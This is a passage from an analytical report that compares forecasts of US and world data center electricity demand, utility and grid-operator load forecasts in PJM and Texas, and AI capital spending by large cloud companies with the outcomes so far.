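| EPRI, US, highest scenario, May 2024 | 2025 | 201 TWh | 234 TWh | 1.16 |
| IEA, world, midpoint of range, July 2024 | 2026 | 2.25% of electricity | about 1.9% (provisional) | 0.84 |
| IEA, world, base case, April 2025 | 2025 | about 477 TWh | 485 TWh | 1.02 |
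| 451 Research, US, June 2025 | end of 2025 | 58 GW | 64.4 GW | 1.11 |
| McKinsey, US, August 2025 | 2025 | 5.2% of electricity | about 5.6% | 1.08 |

Estimates of actual US use could still change. LBNL's figure for 2025 is partly a projection, because its main shipment data end with the third quarter. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, puts 2025 use much higher in its annual review, at nearly 313 TWh, as Canary Media reports. The two may count different facilities. If the higher figure is right, the US forecasts were too low by considerably more. LBNL has also revised old estimates. In 2016 it put US use in 2014 at 70 TWh, but its 2024 report lowered that to 58 TWh.

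### How the forecasts for 2030 have moved

It is too early to score any forecast for 2030. Most forecasters have raised theirs, some by a lot.

| Forecaster | Earlier vintage | Later vintage | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, US | 196–403 TWh (May 2024) | 380–790 TWh (February 2026) | about 1.9 |
| 451 Research, US | 117.1 GW (June 2025) | 183.2 GW (April 2026) | 1.56 |
| Goldman Sachs, world | 165% above 2023 (February 2025) | 220% above 2023 (March 2026) | 1.21 |
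| IEA, world | 945 TWh (April 2025) | 950 TWh (April 2026) | 1.01 |

EPRI (2026) attributes its increase mainly to a surge in projects that developers had announced or begun building. In the new low scenario, developers finish most of the sites now under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. In the high scenario, they finish all the sites in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. EPRI describes the new projections as about 60% higher than its earlier ones, although both ends of the published range nearly doubled. It may have adjusted the older scenarios before comparing them.

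The bank Goldman Sachs forecast in *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025) that data center power demand would grow 165% from 2023 to 2030. It raised the figure to 175% in December 2025 and to 220% in *GS SUSTAIN* (2026). Longport, an investor news service, reports that 220% growth means an extra 905 TWh, which implies a total of about 1,300 TWh in 2030. The bank's analysts expected more AI server shipments and more powerful machines for inference. They also raised their estimate of the US share of the growth from about 50% to about 60%.

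In May 2026 Goldman's commodities team published an even steeper short-range forecast, in which US data centers draw 31 GW in 2025, 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. If 66 GW were the average for 2027, data centers would use about 580 TWh that year, compared with about 370 TWh on LBNL's path. The forecast requires developers to add 36.3 GW of capacity in 2027, more than four times the 8.5 GW they added in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

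The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is far more cautious. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reports that the EIA expects servers to use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, not counting cooling and other equipment. In LBNL's central case, servers would use about 425 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as in the EIA's low case for 2050.

Forecasts of data centers' share of electricity use also depend on forecasts of everyone else's use, so similar shares can imply different amounts of data center demand. For 2030, McKinsey forecasts a share of 11.7% and LBNL 11.8%. LBNL divides 649 TWh by a forecast of about 5,500 TWh for the whole country. EPRI's high scenario implies a national total of about 4,650 TWh, and 649 TWh would be 14% of that.

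### Why the IEA and LBNL disagree about 2030

The IEA's April 2025 outlook implies that US data centers will use about 430 TWh in 2030, while LBNL's central case is 649 TWh. Both organizations estimate electricity use from server shipments, and their 2024 figures are close. LBNL's is 192 TWh, and the IEA expected use to rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, by 2030, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024. Almost the whole gap in 2030 therefore comes from growth rates, about 15% a year for the IEA and 22% for LBNL.

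Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. The assumptions differ partly because the IEA published its outlook before IDC raised its revenue forecast in late 2025, and LBNL published afterward. The IEA also allows for supply constraints in its base case, whereas LBNL does not model any future shortage of grid power or change in the supply chain.

LBNL counted all the world's custom chips as American, which also widens the gap but can't explain most of it. When Smith and colleagues cut shipments of all AI chips by 15%, the 2030 figure fell by 71 TWh, about a third of the difference. Timing can't explain the whole gap either, because the IEA's 2026 update left its global total almost unchanged. The IEA said bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment had made faster growth less likely in the near term. The bottlenecks include a shortage of the fast memory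 that AI chips need, which the IEA expects to last through at least the end of 2027.

The LBNL and IEA outlooks can't both be right. In LBNL's central case, US data center use rises by 457 TWh from 2024 to 2030. In its 2025 outlook, the IEA projected increases of about 175 TWh in China, more than 45 in Europe and about 15 in Japan. Together these come to about 690 TWh, but the IEA expects only about 535 TWh of growth worldwide.

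Data for 2026 should help to show whether LBNL's or the IEA's path is closer. US data centers would use about 302 TWh in 2026 on LBNL's path and about 244 TWh if their use grew steadily at the IEA's rate. The EIA's proposed survey of data centers would cover 2026 and should be able to detect a gap of nearly 60 TWh. Total US electricity use isn't yet enough to tell which path is right, because LBNL's would add 1.6% to national use in 2026 and the IEA's 0.8%, and both are plausible after total growth of 2.4% in 2025.

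### The case that forecasts are too high

In March 2026 Jonathan Koomey and the nonprofit GridLab published a guide for regulators on data center forecasts. Koomey argues that analysts have exaggerated computing's energy use for decades and that developers may inflate or duplicate their requests for power. He urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

In August Koomey gave several reasons why the usual US forecasts are probably at the high end of the plausible range. Companies sell AI services for much less than they cost to deliver, so use could fall when prices rise. Companies may also run short of good training data, and states and towns may restrict new sites. Smaller models, less precise arithmetic and specialized chips could reduce the electricity needed, and phones and laptops could take over some of the work. Koomey acknowledged that AI agents,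 which carry out long tasks on their own, increase demand.

He also argues that technology companies, like utilities, have reasons to estimate high, because they want power available in case they need it. He quotes the chief executive of the power company Vistra, who thinks requests for connection may be three to five times what developers will build. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) had similarly concluded that the way developers do business leads to overestimates of demand.

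The argument about inflated requests is strong against forecasts that count requests or announced projects. It applies to EPRI's 2026 scenarios, though EPRI discounts early-stage projects. It is much weaker against the LBNL and IEA forecasts, which count servers. *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), from the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, found that utilities' forecasts of data center growth exceeded market analysts' estimates, as one would expect if requests inflate the utilities' forecasts.

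The evidence on shipments is mixed. The lower GPU counts, the less busy inference servers and the IEA's old forecast for Europe all support Koomey's warning, but US use in 2025 exceeded every US forecast in the scored table. The IEA also estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, even though the energy used for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The many upward revisions for 2030 are weaker evidence, since forecasters often react to the same announcements and buy data from the same few firms.

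Koomey could still be right, because he expects rapid growth in the near term and doubts only that it will last. He could be right about 2030 even if LBNL's central case is not far off. If US data centers use 302 TWh in 2026 and growth then slows to 14% a year, the rate LBNL estimates for 2024, they will use about 510 TWh in 2030. That is below LBNL's range but still well above the IEA's 430 TWh.

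## Has the load that utilities and grid operators forecast arrived?

Grid operators have forecast the next summer's load fairly accurately, and PJM, the largest US grid operator, underestimated its data center load in 2025. Forecasts that add up customers' requests for power have been much less accurate. The total that Texas utilities gave ERCOT in April 2025 was about 18 GW too high for the summer of 2026. Planners now argue most about forecasts for 2029 and later, and it is too early to check those. But past requests provide enough evidence to estimate how much of the requested load arrives, and how late.

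### PJM's first score

PJM runs the grid in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM forecasts ordinary demand with a statistical model and then adds "large load adjustments", the demand that utilities expect from data centers and other very big customers. In May 2026, PJM published a comparison of the adjustments it had forecast in early 2025 with the peaks that utilities recorded in July 2025 (PJM 2026).

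| PJM zone | Forecast for July 2025 (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | 1.12 |
| AEP (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | 0.98 |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | 1.14 |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | 0.88 |
| These four zones | 7,566 | 8,167 | 1.08 |
| All zones, as PJM published them | 7,735 | 8,167 | 1.06 |

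The last row slightly understates the ratio because it includes 169 MW that PJM had forecast for four more zones, and PJM's chart shows their actual load as zero. Three of those zones have no historical data, and PJM withheld the figure for the Baltimore zone because it comes from a single customer. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) notes that the forecasts may also include other large customers, while the actual figures cover only data centers. The underestimate for data centers alone may therefore have been larger than 8%.

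This was an easy test because PJM made the forecast only about six months ahead, when most of the load was already there. A small error in total load can also mean a large error in growth. If Dominion's data centers had drawn 4,500 MW the summer before, PJM would have forecast growth of 470 MW, and actual growth would have been 1,063 MW, more than twice as much.

Forecasts are harder to check over longer horizons because the older data are incomplete. When PJM made its 2024 forecast, it had no hourly data center records for the New Jersey zone, so the forecast for that zone showed only additional load. PJM later added an estimate of the load that was already there, so any measure of the 2024 forecast's accuracy in that zone would depend partly on that estimate.

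The AEP result is consistent with AEP Ohio's cautious method, which counts only customers with signed agreements. But the AEP zone covers several states, not just Ohio, and one summer is too little evidence to attribute the result to the method.

### Two forecasts for one Texas summer

For the summer of 2026, ERCOT forecast a peak of about 92.2 GW in Texas. The long-term forecast that utilities had supplied a year earlier was 109 GW for the same summer, according to *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), a presentation by three ERCOT executives to its board. The actual peak was 91.1 GW on July 22 (ERCOT, 2026), 5.6 GW above the previous record from August 2023.

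| Forecast of peak load in Texas | Target | Forecast | Actual | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' long-term total, April 2025 | Summer 2025 | 94 GW | below 85.5 GW | below 0.91 |
| Utilities' long-term total, April 2025 | Summer 2026 | 109 GW | 91.1 GW | 0.84 |
| ERCOT's summer forecast, 2026 | Summer 2026 | 92.2 GW | 91.1 GW | 0.99 |

The 2023 record of 85.5 GW still stood, so the 2025 peak must have been lower. The utilities' total was therefore at least 9% too high, even though they made the forecast only a few months before that summer.

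Hot weather probably improved the 2026 ratios. In *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high*, an analysis for the EIA, Mey (2026) reports that sustained high temperatures contributed to that summer's record demand. In a milder summer, the actual peak would have been further below both forecasts.

Slow ramps explain only a small part of the 18 GW gap. By July, ERCOT had approved 9.5 GW of large loads to energize, and the sites' individual peaks that month added up to 4.4 GW. If every approved site had drawn its full load during the peak, Texas would have needed about 5 GW more, or roughly 96 GW. The other 13 GW must come mostly from customers not yet approved to energize, or from errors in the forecast of ordinary demand.

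The error affected planning. In a report published in February 2025, ERCOT used the utilities' load figures and projected a reserve margin of −6.2% for summer 2026, meaning that generating capacity would fall 6.2% short of demand in the hour when demand is highest after subtracting wind and solar output. In July 2026 ERCOT met record demand and issued two notices, one for a geomagnetic storm and one for a planning process that finished late. New solar plants and batteries also helped, so the overestimate of demand explains only part of the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

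### How much requested load turns up

ERCOT had reasons to doubt the utilities' total when publishing it. A 2023 Texas law requires regulators to consider load without a signed interconnection agreement. ERCOT then changed its rules to accept a letter from a utility officer as sufficient evidence that a customer will arrive. Utilities listed 92 loads supported by such letters in 2024 and 281 in 2025. Between those years, their forecast of data center load in 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78.0 GW. Some of that increase came from better coverage, since 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey in 2025 and seven in 2024.

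Vegas and colleagues compared past requests with what had happened to them, and found that:

- large loads due to start in 2022 to 2024 were about 220 days late on average
- data centers due in those years drew 49.8% of the power they had requested
- of the load supported only by an officer's letter and due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025

ERCOT turned these into discounts for its own "adjusted" forecast. For a data center that has asked for 100 MW and has only an officer's letter, the sum is

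100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% ≈ 27.6 MW

For a data center with a signed contract, ERCOT applies only the 49.8% factor, which reduces 100 MW to 49.8 MW. It also moves every start date back by 180 days.

ERCOT uses a much harsher discount for its own budget. It pays its costs with a fee on each unit of electricity, so it would run short of money if it overestimated demand. For that purpose it delays new loads by a full year and counts only 20% of the energy expected from officer-letter loads. The same 100 MW data center then counts as

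100 MW × 20% × 49.8% ≈ 10 MW

ERCOT therefore expects 100 MW, 27.6 MW or 10 MW from the same evidence, depending on how it will use the forecast. That is reasonable, because the consequences of an error differ. If planners build too few transmission lines, customers may go without power, and if ERCOT's finance staff overestimate fee income, they have to find the money elsewhere. But anyone who quotes an ERCOT forecast needs to know which use it was made for.

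### Is 27.6% too low?

The 27.6% probably understates what these sites will eventually draw, partly because ERCOT may be counting delays twice. It checked the officer-letter loads in February 2025, at most 14 months after they were due, and large loads were running about seven months late. Some of the missing 44.6% had probably been delayed rather than cancelled. ERCOT treats the missing 44.6% as if it would never arrive, and also delays the rest by 180 days.

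Another reason is that data centers take time to ramp up to full load. If their due dates were spread evenly over 2022 to 2024, the average due date was mid-2023. With an average delay of seven months, a typical site would have been running for about a year by early 2025. On MISO's default ramp, a site that old would draw only 20 to 40% of its full load, so an average of 49.8% would be a good result.

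New sites also keep the average low, even if every site eventually reaches full load. Suppose developers energize 1 GW of sites a year for three years, and each site draws 20% of its full load in its first year, 40% in its second and 60% in its third. In the third year, the three groups draw 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 GW, for a total of 1.2 GW out of 3 GW, or 40%.

How much this matters depends on which requested amount ERCOT compared with the actual load. Utilities normally supply a ramp schedule with each request. If ERCOT used the amount scheduled for that date, the 49.8% already accounts for the ramp and reflects customers falling behind their own schedules. If it used the final amount, much of the gap should close with time. Vegas and colleagues say only "requested amount", which could mean either.

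Some of the gap is probably permanent, since PG&E's data centers peaked at only about 67% of nameplate load. Using 67% instead of 49.8% raises the estimate for the officer-letter site to 37 MW. If three-quarters of the load backed by such letters also eventually connects, instead of 55.4%, the estimate rises to about 50 MW. A fair long-run range is therefore about 28 to 50 MW for every 100 MW in an officer's letter.

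The rate could also fall. Customers who asked for power to start between 2022 and 2024 made most of their plans before the current rush. Speculators have since joined the queue, so the earlier group's rate may be too high for newer requests.

The newer data don't yet settle the matter. In July 2026, large loads drew 4.4 GW, or 46% of the 9.5 GW that ERCOT had approved. This is close to the earlier 49.8%, but it includes cryptocurrency mines and factories and counts approved sites that had not opened. In its April 2026 monthly recap, ERCOT (2026) used each site's highest draw ever instead of its highest draw that month. On that measure, sites had reached 5.9 GW, and another 3.2 GW was approved but not yet operating, for a realization rate of 65%. The higher rate is better for estimating how much power sites can draw, and the lower one is better for forecasting next summer's peak.

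### Duplicate requests and the price of asking

Realization rates work badly when developers file the same project in several places. Suppose a developer needs one 500 MW site and asks five utilities for power. The five queues then contain 2,500 MW of requests. If each utility applies a 50% realization rate, together they expect 1,250 MW, which is two and a half times the load that arrives if the developer builds the full site. No utility can tell from its own records that the other requests exist.

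Nobody has a reliable count of duplicate requests. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that a substantial part of the 474 GW in the Texas queue may be speculative or duplicative. ERCOT now makes developers disclose any "substantially similar" requests when they apply for the grid study described below. Disclosure gives developers less to gain from filing duplicates, but ERCOT still depends on what they tell it.

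Charging developers for the power they request is a more direct test. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center requests around Columbus in 2023 because it lacked the transmission capacity to serve them. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a tariff that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests totaled about 30 GW before the tariff and about 13 GW afterward.

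More than half of the requested load therefore disappeared once developers had to commit money. Some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects that developers took to states with easier terms, which would lower AEP Ohio's figure without lowering the national total. But the drop is consistent with the Texas evidence, and it happened before anyone had built a power plant for those customers.

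The tariff also discourages developers from requesting more power than they will use. A Texas data center that requested 100 MW and drew 49.8 MW paid little extra for the unused capacity. Under Ohio's terms, it would pay for 85 MW, 1.7 times what it used. If other utilities copy the tariff, their realization rates should rise, and a forecaster who keeps applying a 50% discount to new requests will underestimate the load.

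Texas regulators, by contrast, dropped a proposed non-refundable fee in September 2026 and gave developers more time to meet energization deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Both changes make it easier to hold a place in the queue, so Texas requests will probably remain a weaker guide to future load than Ohio's.

Georgia Power keeps speculative projects in its pipeline but discounts them in its forecast. Its pipeline of possible large customers has reached 68 GW, while the long-term plan it filed in January 2025 forecast growth of about 8.2 GW over six years, roughly an eighth as much. The pipeline runs further into the 2030s, but most of the difference comes from the probability the utility assigns to each project. The forecast's accuracy depends on those probabilities, and Georgia Power has few completed data centers to base them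 on. It is too early to judge the forecast because most of the new load is due near the end of the decade.

### How Texas set aside a forecast of 368 GW

In April 2026, state rules required ERCOT to publish a new long-term forecast, again based largely on what utilities submitted. It put demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the highest demand the grid had ever met. More than 250 GW of that came from large-load requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, immediately said he believed the forecast was too high. ERCOT (2026) also described it in the accompanying press release as "not a prediction of what will be built".

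A comparison with the previous year's forecast supports his doubts. In April 2025, the utilities' forecasts for 2029 totaled 197 GW. A year later, they totaled 278 GW, according to ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). The total had risen 41% in 12 months, while actual load in the first year that could be checked was below the forecast.

The forecast also has demand growing much faster than Texas added generating capacity in past expansions. A similar comparison would have shown that the 1999 *Forbes* forecast was implausible. Demand in Texas would have to rise by 187 GW in three years, from 91 GW in 2026 to 278 GW in 2029. Developers added almost 25 GW of wind and solar capacity in the three years before April 2025, one of the fastest expansions in the state's history. In the early 2000s, adding 27 GW of gas plants took five years. Some data centers will bring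 their own generators, but probably not enough to close the gap.

ERCOT offered the state's Public Utility Commission two ways to correct the forecast. One was to apply a new realization rate. ERCOT would check how many of the computing loads listed by utilities in 2025 and due by March 1, 2026 had energized, and discount the rest of the forecast accordingly. The other was to count only projects that passed the entry tests for "Batch Zero", a one-time study of many large loads together. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and the commission chose it on June 18.

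Batch Zero sorts each request into one of three groups. Projects with finished studies become "base load" and keep the power already allocated to them. Less advanced projects become "studied load", and ERCOT works out how much of their request the grid can serve. ERCOT excludes the rest, which must wait for a later batch. To qualify as base load without being energized, a typical project must show that it controls its site, has ordered equipment with long delivery times, has signed a general contractor, and has posted financial security. ERCOT (2026) expected in its June monthly recap that more than 100 GW of the roughly 450 GW in the queue would qualify as base or studied load. The Houston utility CenterPoint expected 14 GW of its own requests to qualify, according to *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026).

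Batch Zero should give a much better forecast than the 368 GW. Without a further discount, though, its forecast for the next few years could still be too high, because it measures how much power developers have committed to request, and the data centers that ERCOT tracked from 2022 to 2024 drew only half of what they requested. Its forecast for 2032 could be too low, because developers who have not yet bought land could still open a site by then. The realization-rate option would have based the forecast on what customers had done, but it would have applied the same rate to serious and speculative requests.

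ERCOT has not yet produced the final Batch Zero figure. It was supposed to classify the projects by August 7, but on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the process and barred all of them from going forward until it was finished. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* lists what he asked regulators to examine, including who owns each project, how much power and water it expects to use and whether it will generate its own electricity. ERCOT gave utilities provisional classifications on September 3, but its notice, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), contains no total. ERCOT plans to file the results of its checks on December 10, a week before the commission meets to discuss them.

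Other estimates of the Texas peak are far below 368 GW. In July, Texas Tribune reporter Cobler (2026) wrote in *ERCOT* that demand would double by 2032, which implies about 170 to 180 GW. In September, Utility Dive cited an ERCOT forecast of 154 GW by 2035 and a forecast from the consultancy Ascend Analytics of 120 GW in 2030. ERCOT's 2032 figure is higher than its 2035 figure, probably because the two rest on different assumptions about large loads. None of these forecasts can be checked yet.

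### What the pause does to the scores

The governor's order will make the Texas figures for late 2026 and 2027 harder to interpret. In a presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines that needed only approval to switch on by the end of 2026. They expect their combined peak load to reach 6.6 GW over five years. If they ramp up evenly, the pause removes about 1.3 GW from their first year. The order did not affect the July record, which was set 12 days earlier.

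The audit could have a much larger effect on later years. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the audit could delay almost 50 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion. Anyone scoring a Texas forecast for 2027 will need to separate load that never existed from load that the state held back. A forecaster who assumed that Texas would keep connecting customers quickly will have misjudged the politics but may have been right about demand.

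Some nearer-term forecasts will be easy to check. ERCOT expects six large loads totaling about 2.0 GW to energize in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 more, totaling about 6.9 GW, in the second. Together they would add almost as much load in six months as ERCOT had approved to energize in total by July 2026. The projects must first pass the audit and a stability study. If they open on time, that will suggest the average delay of 220 days is out of date, but if most of them slip past the summer, they will have repeated the pattern of 2022 to 2024.

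### Are the national forecasts for 2030 too high?

Grid Strategies reported in November 2025 that utilities' forecasts added up to about 90 GW of data center growth by 2030, while market analysts expected about 65 GW. It concluded that utilities had probably overestimated data center growth by roughly 25 GW, or about 15% of the 166 GW of growth they forecast for all kinds of customers.

LBNL's count of servers gives some support to the lower figure. In its central case, US data centers use 415 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, which raises their average draw by 47 GW. If their average draw is three-quarters of their peak, peak load rises by about 63 GW. Double counting in the utilities' queues can't have affected this result.

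The 25 GW gap that Grid Strategies found is a reasonable estimate of how far utilities and analysts disagreed in late 2025. It is weaker evidence of how wrong the utilities will turn out to be, because it depends on the analysts being right, and they have been raising their forecasts quickly. 451 Research most recently raised its 2030 forecast by 66 GW, more than twice the gap. The firm's figures cover more than new data centers, so they aren't directly comparable, but a revision that large could turn an overestimate by utilities into an underestimate. Analysts also underestimated US data centers in 2025, as did utilities in PJM.

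In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecasts of peak load for the next several years, partly because it had vetted utilities' large-load submissions more strictly. It still expected rapid growth into the 2030s. These cuts are compatible with the accuracy report, in which PJM's forecast for 2025 was slightly too low, because that report mostly tested how well PJM estimated demand from sites already running, while vetting removes projects that have yet to open.

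The later years of the January 2026 forecast also rely more on areas with no track record. Dominion, AEP, ComEd and PSEG accounted for almost all of the large load that PJM measured in July 2025, but they account for 75% of the large load forecast for 2030. The share of PPL, a Pennsylvania utility with no historical data in PJM's report, rises from 1.6% in 2026 to 12.9% in 2030. Four more zones submitted large-load forecasts for the first time in 2026, all starting in 2028 or later. PJM plans to repeat its accuracy report every May, but it can check the forecasts for these areas only if their utilities submit metered data.

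## Did analysts and companies predict AI spending correctly?

Every year since 2024, the largest cloud companies' capital spending has been 30 to 50% higher than analysts forecast around the start of the year. The companies' own first guidance, the spending plan they give investors each winter, has also been too low, usually by 10 to 25%. Texas utilities, by contrast, forecast far more electricity demand than materialized. But part of the extra spending went to higher memory chip prices, and some of the buildout is never counted as capital spending.

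Scores for 2026 are provisional because the companies have not yet reported their fourth quarter, and forecasts for later years can't be scored yet.

### Analysts' forecasts since 2024

Data providers count slightly different groups of hyperscalers, and only some include leased equipment, so the outcomes below all come from one series by the asset manager Vanguard. In that series, hyperscalers spent $154 billion in 2023, a little less than in 2022. The forecasts are consensus figures, which average Wall Street analysts' estimates. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20%. The start-of-year forecasts apply that rate to Vanguard's totals. Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026) cites Goldman data for the two September 2024 forecasts. Kindig discloses in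 her investment newsletter that she owns Nvidia shares.

| Target year | When analysts made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Start of 2024 | about $185 billion | $241 billion | 1.30 |
| 2025 | September 2024 | $253 billion | $416 billion | 1.64 |
| 2025 | Start of 2025 | about $290 billion | $416 billion | 1.44 |
| 2026 | September 2024 | $284 billion | $777 billion (provisional) | 2.7 |
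| 2026 | Late 2025 | $527 billion | $777 billion (provisional) | 1.47 |

Kindig calculates that actual spending was 25% above early forecasts in 2024 and 62% above them in 2025, and that guidance for 2026 is 158% above. Her 2024 figure is close to the 30% in the table. Her 2025 figure seems to compare an outcome that includes finance leases (long leases that companies account for much like purchases) with a forecast that leaves them out. In the third quarter of 2025, Goldman's group of hyperscalers spent $106 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts finance leases, and its figures imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone spent about $114 billion. Correcting for this makes little difference to the 2025 result. Vanguard's figure for actual spending is 64% above the forecast, and the $394 billion that Goldman's data showed late in 2025 for that year is 56% above it.

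Her three percentages are for different forecast horizons, so they don't by themselves show that forecasters are getting rapidly worse. The 158% is for a forecast that analysts made 16 months before 2026 began. For forecasts made around the start of the year, the ratios are 1.30, 1.44 and 1.47, so accuracy at that horizon has barely changed since 2025.

The consensus in January 2026 was also far too low. *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put it at almost $500 billion for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. By October, the four companies other than Apple planned to spend $720–740 billion. Microsoft's plan includes finance leases, which the January figure probably does not. In the two quarters to September 2026, the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment was 13% below its reported capex. Reducing Microsoft's plan by 13% brings the four companies' total to about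 $708 billion, or about 1.4 times the January consensus.

Analysts forecast in late 2025 that spending growth would soon slow, but it did not. In December, according to Goldman Sachs, they expected year-over-year growth in hyperscaler capex to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, spending by the four companies Fitzgerald counts was 84% higher than a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in October that JPMorgan analysts expected growth of 60% in 2025 and 30% in 2026, but Vanguard's figures imply that growth in 2026 will be about 87%.

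Even forecasts made with four months left in 2025 were slightly low. In August, the consensus forecast for capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft was $350 billion for 2025 and $402 billion for 2026 (Nguyen and Bary, 2025, *A $400 billion bonanza?*). S&P Global (2026) later put 2025 spending at $379 billion for what seems to be the same four companies plus Apple, whose capital spending is comparatively small.

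Analysts have revised their forecasts for 2027 even more. Barron's' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) compares early and current estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. By August 2026, the consensus for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183%, compared with an average of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Microsoft rose least, by 78%. Alphabet's rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, and Oracle's rose by almost as large a percentage.

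### Companies raised their guidance again and again

Company guidance has been more accurate than outside forecasts, but still too low. Greater accuracy is expected because companies know their own orders. The ratios use the midpoint of each guidance range, and the latest guidance for 2025 is from October of that year.

| Company and year ($ billions) | Consensus before guidance | First guidance | Latest guidance | Latest ÷ consensus | Latest ÷ first guidance |
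|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 58.7 | 75 | 91–93 | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| Meta, 2025 | 50.7 | 60–65 | 70–72 | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | – | 175–185 | 195–205 | – | 1.11 |
| Amazon, 2026 | – | 200 | 220 | – | 1.10 |
| Meta, 2026 | nearly 110 | 115–135 | 135–145 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2026 | 371 | 505 | 560 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | – | 190 (April) | 170 | – | 0.89 |

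The 2025 figures come from S&P Global, TrendForce (a market research firm), and Nguyen and Bary. The 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald, Kindig, Otto and Microsoft.

Analysts underestimated the three companies' 2026 spending by $189 billion. About 70% of that error, $134 billion, became clear within days, when the companies published their plans. The other $55 billion came from increases the companies announced later in the year. An analyst who waited until February and copied the companies' guidance would have avoided most of the error. Forecasts from the credit research firm CreditSights show the same pattern. In November 2025, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast that the top five hyperscalers would spend about $602 billion in 2026. In February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) raised the forecast to about $750 billion. By August, first-half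 spending plus analysts' estimates for the second half came to $799 billion for the five companies that Barron's follows.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their spending guidance at least 11 times in 2025 and 2026 and never cut it. Alphabet raised its 2025 guidance from $75 billion to $85 billion and then to $91–93 billion, and raised its 2026 range twice. Some of Meta's changes raised only the bottom of its range, which also made the guidance more precise.

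Microsoft lowered its capex forecast twice in 2026, for reasons other than weak demand. In July it cut the forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion because of a change in how it accounts for leases. In October it cut it to about $170 billion because, Microsoft said, some capacity it was renting from other companies arrived late. Capex for the September quarter was $45.2 billion, compared with the more than $50 billion Microsoft had forecast. The company expects the late deliveries in the first half of 2027, so the October cut mostly delays spending until the next year.

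Alphabet and Meta could also fall short of their latest 2026 guidance. To reach its range, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 23% more than in its record third quarter. Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion, or 41% more than in its record quarter. Both have raised quarterly spending quickly, but a shortfall of a few billion dollars at either company would not be surprising.

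### Nvidia's $600 billion

Nvidia sells most of the AI chips that hyperscalers buy. On an August 2025 earnings call, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly said the top four hyperscalers were spending about $600 billion a year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims $600B in annual capital spending* (2025), the companies' guidance and analysts' estimates for 2025 came to only $400–450 billion, even with Oracle included. Nvidia then explained that Huang's number was for data center infrastructure across the whole industry.

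Huang's claim was too high for 2025, when the four companies spent about 70% of the amount he gave. As a forecast for 2026 it would have been too low, since the four now plan to spend about $730 billion, but it was closer than the $402 billion analysts were then forecasting. That may have been luck, but Nvidia also sees its customers' orders well before investors do.

Analysts have also raised their forecasts of Nvidia's revenue steeply, though the published comparison overstates how wrong they were. Kindig reports that the estimate for Nvidia's next fiscal year rose from about $245 billion in mid-2025 to $561.5 billion in August 2026. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so the first estimate is for the year ending in January 2027 and the second is probably for the year ending in January 2028. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much analysts revised their forecast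 for either year.

The same problem affects the largest jump, about $90 billion in one week in early February 2026. Kindig links it to the hyperscalers' new guidance, but the target year would have changed at about the same time. The guidance probably raised expectations for Nvidia, but the chart can't show by how much.

### More computers or dearer ones?

A company that spends 10% more than planned may have bought 10% more equipment, or paid 10% more for the same equipment. The ratio of actual to planned spending is the price ratio multiplied by the quantity ratio, and only quantity affects power demand and computing capacity.

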